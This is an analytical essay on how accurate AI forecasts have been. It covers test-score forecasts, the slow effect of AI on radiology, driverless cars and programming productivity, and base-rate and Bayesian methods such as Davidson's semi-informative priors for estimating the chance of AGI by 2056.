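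In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system that writes proofs in the formal language Lean, produced a proof of Erdős problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved it more or less on its own. Searches found similar results proved by similar methods, but no earlier proof of the problem itself. Lean can check that each step follows from the ones before, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches what Erdős meant and that nobody had already proved it.

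Successes like this are also more visible than the failed attempts, which are more numerous. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), a team led by Google DeepMind tried 700 of the problems marked open and settled 13. Eight of those already had published solutions. The solutions to the other five seemed to be new and the AI's own work, which is a success rate of 0.7%. The team suspected that these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them.

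That was early in the year, and models have improved since. Planned Obsolescence describes AI proving dozens of obscure theorems by the summer. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, and warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a forecast that looked bold at the time. Each of the seven problems carries a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result on one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. If mathematicians accept that the result answers the prize question, the forecast will have come true 14 years before its deadline.

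### Errors in both directions

Forecasts of complete machines, such as a household robot or a machine with general intelligence, have mostly been too optimistic. Since 2021, forecasts of AI scores on particular tests have more often been too low. Whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate progress on one kind of target is therefore a poor guide to how they will err on the other.

| Forecast | What it said | What happened | Error |
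|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Machine fools judges 30% of the time by about 2000 | Clear success in 2025 | Too hopeful |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Computer chess champion by 1968 | Computer beat the champion in 1997 | Too hopeful |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 | Not yet | Too hopeful |
| Levy, 1968 | No program beats him by 1978 | He lost in 1989 | None |
| Dreyfus, 1972 | Programs cannot master translation | Machines translate routinely | Too cautious |
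| Hofstadter, 1979 | No program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Deep Blue, 1997 | Too cautious |
| Brooks, 2018 | Conversational agent with long-term memory in use by 2025 | Not yet, in his judgement | Too hopeful |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Too cautious |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold standard in July 2025 | Too cautious |
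| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | 62% on Cybench | 82% | Too cautious |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified | 80.9%, on a faulty test | Too hopeful |
| Enthusiast, for 2025 | 75% on Humanity's Last Exam | 37.2% | Too hopeful |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman programmer in March 2027 | Progress at 65%, later 75%, of the predicted pace | Too hopeful so far |
| Expert panel | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 33% | Too cautious |

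## What AI does in tests and what it changes at work

A sceptic can accept that AI systems often beat forecasts of their test scores and still suspect that the changes people imagined at work will come decades late or never. Radiology and driverless cars are good cases for checking this, because well-informed people promised changes in both by specific dates, and enough time has passed to see what went wrong.

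### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel prize, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though Inside Story quotes him as adding that it might take ten. His forecast about capability has held up much better than his advice about jobs.

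A year later, researchers released CheXNet, a model they had trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that CheXNet detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and that newer models beat radiologists in benchmark tests on hundreds of diseases. By February 2026, US regulators had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026).

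Yet American hospitals are short of radiologists. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Works in Progress puts average pay that year at $520,000, up 48% since 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over the same period, so the real increase was closer to 9%. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a higher figure for 2025, $571,000. The number of radiologists has also grown, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their employment to rise by another 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Imaging technicians are scarce too. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) puts the shortage in the San Francisco Bay Area at 600. According to CNN, Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly.

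The models are less reliable in hospitals than in tests, which is one cause of the delay. Most detect a single finding in a single type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a day's work. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a hospital it wasn't trained on, because equipment and patients differ. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Álvaro Palazón, a Spanish radiologist quoted in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, thinks AI is about as good as an ordinary radiologist at reading emergency chest and bone images, but worse than a specialist.

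An accurate model can also make doctors less careful. By 2010, American clinics used earlier software on about 74% of mammograms, after trials had suggested that it helped radiologists find more cancers. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts spotted barely half of the malignant tumours, while those who read the same films without them spotted 68%. The gap was widest where the software had missed the tumour, probably because doctors took the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

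Law and insurance add to the delay. US regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, because one hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. European law requires a radiologist to supervise the software.

Interpreting images is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that it took just 36% of radiologists' time. If AI did all of that work instantly, and each patient still needed the same amount of a radiologist's other work, a radiologist could handle 1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56 times as many patients. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if demand grew by less than 56%. Demand can grow that much, since the use of imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, after hospitals replaced film with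 digital images, which made radiologists faster.

However, this result depends heavily on the 36% figure. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the study's total includes teaching, meals and surgical procedures, which many radiologists rarely do or which nobody proposes to automate. If radiologists who mainly read images spend 60% of their working time on interpretation, the same calculation gives 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, so demand would have to grow by 150% to keep everyone employed.

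The software's cost explains little of the delay, since CheXNet is free and runs on a single consumer graphics chip. The main obstacle seems to be reliability outside the test, partly because regulators and insurers worry about it too. But even if AI read images with perfect reliability, radiologists would still have plenty of other work.

### Driverless cars

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, eight years later. Brin's forecast missed by more than Mullins's margin, which is a year and a half for a five-year forecast. In 2018 Waymo announced that Jaguar would build up to 20,000 cars for it in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. Elon Musk said in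 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

Waymo now runs a real business, but it is much smaller than the company announced. It had opened in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). A recall that November covered its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, less than a quarter of the size planned in 2018 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In California, Waymo completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in September, a record for the state.

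Waymo has grown fast from a low base, from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report. Uber completes more than a million passenger trips an hour worldwide, according to the same report, so Waymo's weekly total amounted to less than half an hour of Uber's business.

Tesla is further behind, although its figures are harder to interpret. It had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless cars in November, against Waymo's 1,321, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026) reports that Tesla had 34 cars to cover its Houston zone when it enlarged the zone in October. In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, compared with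 more than 200 million for Waymo. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that Tesla did not make clear whether its total includes miles with a human supervisor.

Driverless cars handle ordinary traffic well, and their remaining failures mostly involve unusual situations. In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight Waymo cars entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered closed freeway lanes on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide, as The Straits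 Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports.

Fixing one of these faults can also take more than one attempt. In 2025 Waymo updated all its cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. US regulators are now investigating whether the update worked, because most of the incidents they know of happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

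Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND pointed out in 2016 that showing a car is safe takes a great deal of driving. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet were just as dangerous, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be e^(−n/100,000,000), which falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. A company would therefore need to drive about that far without a death to be fairly sure that its cars were safer. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company needs fewer miles to compare injury rates. Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do.

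Reliability therefore explains most of the delay in driverless cars too. Law mattered less at first. Texas, for example, allowed driverless cars in 2017, years before companies had many to run. Regulators have intervened more since then, but largely in response to mistakes on the road. Cost may matter more as the services grow. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). A taxi driver's other tasks were a smaller obstacle than a radiologist's, because the job is mostly driving.

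### Half the time and four times in five

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how reliably AI models complete computer tasks, mostly in software. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes four times in five. Length here means the time a skilled person takes, not the time the model takes.

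On METR's older set of tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The fitted curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons imply that k is about 0.58. The same curve then gives a horizon of about 7 minutes for 90% success and about 7 seconds for 99%. The last figure is too far from most of METR's tasks to take literally, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks when a job allows few mistakes.

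Task length alone doesn't explain all the failures. If a model had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested, its 80% horizon would be about 32% of its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Its measured 80% horizon is only 27 minutes, which suggests that the model also fails at some short tasks because it does that kind of task badly. An employer who knows which kinds of task the model does well can work around this by giving it only those.

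The horizons of the leading models have since grown so much that METR has trouble measuring them precisely. It put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, and that of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, and it described its June estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

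### What programmers get done

AI should affect programming before other work, because the models are good at it and programmers can adopt them without waiting for a regulator. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity, measured by pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check.

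He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. But other things at the company changed during that time. To isolate the effect of AI, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to developers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised the logarithm of output by 0.38, which means e^0.38 ≈ 1.46 times as many pull requests.

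Even that estimate is uncertain, because the developers chose when and how much to use AI. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI estimated average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither of them significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it did not limit its developers' use of AI. The gain was about 44% in newer projects but about 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

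The extra code gave each reviewer about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68% as automated reviews became more common. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, so quality did not obviously collapse, although this measure misses many kinds of defect. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

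Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the process. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The effects of using autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent together shrink at nearly every stage:

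| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

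Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI's output substitutes for human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Suppose code (X) and human effort on reviewing and testing it (H) count equally, and both start at 1. Output is then

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code while human effort stays the same, output rises by about 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. This limit assumes people still do the later stages, so it would rise if AI could also reliably review and release software.

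Time savings on individual tasks have been hard to measure. In an experiment in early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced developers could use AI on each task, and they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. In a second experiment with newer tools (METR, 2026), developers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits took about 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect.

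METR considers the second experiment unreliable and thinks the real benefit is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. The experiment therefore left out tasks on which AI saves the most time.

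### Adoption across companies

The US Census Bureau regularly asks companies whether they use AI. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then began asking about AI in any business function, and about 18% said yes. Most of that jump came from the change of question, so a chart that joins the two series exaggerates how fast adoption grew. On the new question alone, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026.

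These figures count a company as a user however little it uses AI. The consultancy McKinsey also asks about results. In its August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of all companies reporting any effect on earnings was flat at 37%. This supports the sceptic, though executives may not know how much of their earnings to attribute to AI. And if every company in an industry becomes more efficient, competition may force them to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices.

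### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a general view from this kind of evidence in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They class electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They separate inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations learning to use them. They expect that process to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

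The argument's main precedent is electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half around 1920, according to the economic historian Paul David. At first, factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove all the machines. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. Manufacturing productivity did not grow quickly until the 1920s.

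The software studies fit this account well, because companies have sped up coding faster than they have reorganised the work around it. But the delay in electrification had causes that AI partly avoids. Factory owners had to replace expensive buildings and equipment, while an office worker can start using a chatbot in minutes. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues similarly in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals often adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. A sufficiently capable AI might also help to reorganise a company, which an electric motor could not do for a factory.

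### Whether AI can speed up its own development

Another reply is that AI companies can use their models to do AI research. They don't need a hospital, insurer or outside customer to agree, so the usual delays would hardly apply. If research then sped up, the models might become reliable enough to remove some of the obstacles elsewhere.

The companies' own figures support this. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It later said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models for those ratings, and a share of code is a poor measure of research, as the gap between commits and releases shows. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research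 intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. People still intervened in over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers turned out much the same. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that AI is now better at coding experiments than at choosing and interpreting them.

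A large acceleration in AI research should eventually make the best models improve faster. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability, and the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose by 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year, which is only slightly faster than the trend. The index may not yet reflect an acceleration, because the share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose only during 2026 and a new model takes months to build. AI may also already be helping researchers keep up a pace that would otherwise have slowed.

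Faster research could shorten delays most for driverless cars and medical imaging, where the main problem has been reliability. It would do less to shorten delays caused by insurers wanting years of claims data or patients needing a doctor to explain a scan.

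## Turning the historical record into a probability

Suppose someone forecasts at the end of 2026 that AGI will exist by the end of 2056. AGI here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost, as defined in Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). A reader can get a starting probability from the record of past forecasts and then adjust it for evidence about AI. The arithmetic is simple, but each step involves a choice that can greatly change the answer.

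### The reference class and the evidence

Mullins found that 37% of long-range technology forecasts came true on time, and Albright found that about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication came true. Either figure could serve as the starting point for estimating the probability.

To adjust it, the reader needs the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the forecast will come true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the forecast will fail. The rule for using it, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

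odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that by 2030 an AI system does 90% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index as well as the professionals did. A reader might think this 60% likely if AGI arrives by 2056 and 20% likely if it doesn't, a ratio of 3 to 1 in favour. A probability of 37% means odds of 37/63 ≈ 0.59. Multiplying by three gives odds of 1.76, which is a probability of 1.76/2.76 ≈ 64%. If scores stall for years instead, the ratio might be 3 to 1 against, and the reader would divide the odds by three.

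| Starting point | Before | 3 to 1 in favour | 3 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range technology forecasts | 37% | 64% | 16% |
| Computing and communication forecasts | 80% | 92% | 57% |

Switching from the first class to the second multiplies the odds by almost seven, so here the choice of class matters more than the evidence. Someone who starts from computing and sees unfavorable evidence ends up at 57%, close to the 64% of someone who starts from technology in general and sees favorable evidence.

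These percentages are only illustrations, because the two base rates measure different things. Mullins's margin for a forecast of 2056 runs from 2047 to 2065, so AGI arriving in 2040 would count as a miss, even though it would already exist by 2056. Albright's judges asked only whether an innovation had arrived by 2000.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who picks the computing class because developers already have working AI systems can't raise the odds again because those systems exist. Similarly, if one better language model produced high scores on two tests, a forecaster can't multiply the odds by 3 for each score.

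### Seventy years without success

Another approach is to estimate the chance of AGI in the next 30 years from the failure to build it so far. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a similar problem. If all you know is that the sun has risen on each of the last N days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day and that, before any observations, every value of that chance was equally plausible. The answer is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of sunrises after adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure to the days observed.

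For AI, we can treat each year since the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 as a trial that might have produced AGI. By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failures. The chance of another in 2027 is 71/72, the chance of one more in 2028 is 72/73, and so on. The chance of 30 more failures in a row is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 100/101 = 71/101

because everything else cancels. The chance of AGI by the end of 2056 is therefore 30/101, or about 30%.

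Davidson explains why we shouldn't trust this figure. The same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Even Herbert Simon, in 1965, allowed twenty years for it. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Changing the trial from one year to two lowers the chance of success in the first decade from 91% to 83%, while changing it to a month raises the chance to 99%.

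Davidson keeps Laplace's method but chooses the chance of success in the first year by looking at comparable projects. He calls the result a "semi-informative prior". If the first-year chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. Davidson prefers N = 300 for AGI, which gives a probability of 30/399, or about 7.5%, that it arrives by 2056.

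The figure of 1 in 300 comes from several rough analogies. Davidson listed 11 great successes of science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. He settled on a 25% chance of success in a century, allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, and this corresponds to 1 in 300 for the first year. He also considered well-known mathematical conjectures, of which about one in 170 is resolved each year. He thought anything between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 was reasonable, which gives a 2.7% to 15% chance of AGI by 2056. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

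Past failures lower the estimate only slightly. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, then 70 years of failure reduce the annual chance to 1 in 370, a drop of less than a fifth. A sceptic who wants a figure much below 7.5% has to argue that AGI always looked extremely hard, because the decades of failure don't lower the estimate that far on their own.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability, and called the method useless. Davidson argues that the formula can describe someone's uncertainty about the total effort AGI will require, without their having to believe in separate trials. This answers the objection about meaning, but choosing N is still a matter of judgement.

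### When failure suggests impossibility

Both calculations assume that people will build AGI eventually if they keep trying. Suppose instead that someone in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, perhaps because they found one of the in-principle arguments against it plausible. How much should 70 years of failure raise that figure?

If AGI is impossible, 70 failures were certain. If it is possible and Laplace's assumption is right, the chance of 70 failures in a row was

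1/2 × 2/3 × … × 70/71 = 1/71

so the probability that AGI is impossible is now

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/71) ≈ 95%

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of 70 failures was 299/369 ≈ 0.81 even if AGI is possible. The probability that it is impossible then rises only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.81) ≈ 24%

The 70 failures favour impossibility by a likelihood ratio of 71 to 1 under Laplace's assumption, but by only about 1.2 to 1 under Davidson's. The ratios differ because failure is evidence of impossibility only to the extent that we would expect success by now if it were possible. Similarly, an hour without a bus suggests that the service isn't running if buses are due every ten minutes, but it is almost no evidence of that if only one is due each day.

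Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible also changes the forecast for 2056. The chance of AGI by then falls from 30% to about 1.6% under Laplace's assumption, and from 7.5% to about 5.7% under Davidson's. Laplace's assumption, which had given the much higher figure, now gives the lower one. Davidson regards such extreme swings as a reason to reject assumptions that give AGI a high chance in the first year.

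### Steps that must all succeed and routes that need not

A forecaster can also list the advances AGI requires and estimate the chance of each. Suppose AGI requires five further advances, and each has an 80% chance of arriving by 2056. If the advances are independent, the chance of AGI by then is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

Now suppose any one of five methods would be enough to produce AGI, and each has a 20% chance of working by 2056. If the methods are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one works is about 67%. Several methods that will each probably fail can therefore give better overall odds than a single path that requires every step to succeed, even if each step is likely to.

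In *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that pessimists tend to treat a problem as a chain of necessary steps when it has many routes. They show that one design won't work and conclude that nobody will reach the goal. Someone who said engineers couldn't keep shrinking vacuum tubes would have been right, but computers went on improving because engineers switched to transistors. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several ways of producing the material for a bomb, each with formidable obstacles, and needed only one to work. AI researchers also changed routes, from hand-written rules to learning from examples.

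Gwern accepts the pessimist's reasoning if a law of physics rules out every design, or if every design depends on the same very difficult step. A sceptic about AGI therefore has to identify such a step and show that it cannot be avoided, which is harder than finding a fault in today's language models.

But having several routes doesn't guarantee success, and Gwern's examples are mostly projects that succeeded. Fusion researchers have worked for decades on reactors that use magnets and reactors that use lasers, and nobody has built a power station of either kind.

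In practice, methods also tend to fail together. For example, all current approaches to AGI need chips, electricity and investors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared obstacle blocks all five methods, and that otherwise each has an independent 40% chance of working. Each method still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46%, compared with 67% if the methods were fully independent. If the methods always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is 20%.

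Assuming independence overstates the chance that at least one of several routes will work, but it understates the chance of completing several steps that are all necessary. If one discovery tends to bring the others with it, the chance of completing all five steps is higher than 33%, and could be as high as 80%.

AGI has features of both. By most definitions a system needs many different abilities, but developers can use any method to produce each one. Davidson tested how much the need for several achievements matters by comparing models in which AGI required one, two or 100 achievements, each set to give AGI the same chance of arriving in the first century. His estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose slightly with the number required, from 4.2% for one to 5.4% for two and 6.9% for 100. Requiring several achievements makes success in the early decades very unlikely, so more of the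 chance falls later. This result depends on his making no assumption about how many of the achievements were still missing in 2020.

### Effort, definitions and direct evidence

Counting calendar years gives 1976 the same weight as 2026, although far more people now work on AI, with far better computers. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. A year of AI research then contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field (ln 1.11 ÷ ln 1.043). If we apply this ratio to the past 70 years and the next 30, the chance of AGI by 2056 rises from 7.5% to about 14%.

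More trials mean more past failures as well as more future chances, but if AGI is hard, the future chances matter more. The calculation also assumes that the field keeps growing by 11% a year for three decades, which it may not do. Davidson got a larger increase by counting growth in the computing power behind the biggest AI systems. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. After combining these and giving some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, he estimated 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

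The number of failures also depends on what counts as success. If the goal is Turing's five-minute conversation test, the count ends in 2025 at the latest, and Ethan Mollick already calls one model "almost" AGI. Davidson admits that his analogies are too vague to reflect small changes in the definition.

The most serious objection is that these methods leave out what AI systems can do. Davidson left this out deliberately. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. He intended the answer as a starting point, and he notes that such a calculation would be useless for predicting when the next iPhone will come out if Apple had already announced the date.

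In 2021 the direct evidence mostly pointed to a longer wait. Davidson thought the systems of the time might be weak enough to rule out AGI before the end of 2025, and allowing for this cut his estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Since then AI systems have learned to converse fluently and have solved open mathematical problems, and they can now do about two fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. A person who came out of isolation now would have good reason to raise the estimate, though people disagree widely about how much.

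### What forecasters expect at the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its newest forecast on 10 November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's dates much earlier. The two organizations forecast different events and attach different conditions.

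| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial AI system outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | It happens before 2100 (80% chance) | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
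| Forecasting Research Institute, median superforecaster | The same | The same (80% chance) | 50% by 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | "Superhuman AI Researcher": an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | "Top-Expert-Dominating AI": AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

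It would be easy to misread the panel's 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But the experts gave that date on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, which they think 80% likely. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. For 2056 it is roughly 48%. (These figures combine the medians of separate answers, so they are approximate.)

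Getting from Davidson's starting point of 7.5% to the panel's forecast of 48% would take direct evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11. Starting from 14%, it would take a ratio of about 6. The definitions differ somewhat, but ratios of that size seem reasonable given how much AI systems have improved since 2021.

The AI Futures Project's forecast requires far stronger evidence. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI in 2027 alone is 1 in 370. Raising that to 35% takes a likelihood ratio of about 200, and raising it to 65% takes nearly 700. Evidence can be that strong, since an event is unlikely to fall in any particular year until there are definite signs that it will. For a new phone, an announced release date would easily be enough. But the evidence for AGI in 2027 has to be much more likely if AGI is a year away than if it is ten or thirty years away.

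Lifland and colleagues say they were influenced most by a report from METR, which had looked at Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Several simple extrapolations then give arrival dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

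Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. This suggests that something unexpected happened, but also that the model was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the group had already changed its methods in August because nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers.

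In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes how much the acceleration shows. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though they leave open how much AI contributed. If money could have produced the same acceleration, we might well have seen it even with AGI decades away, and the likelihood ratio is much smaller than 200.

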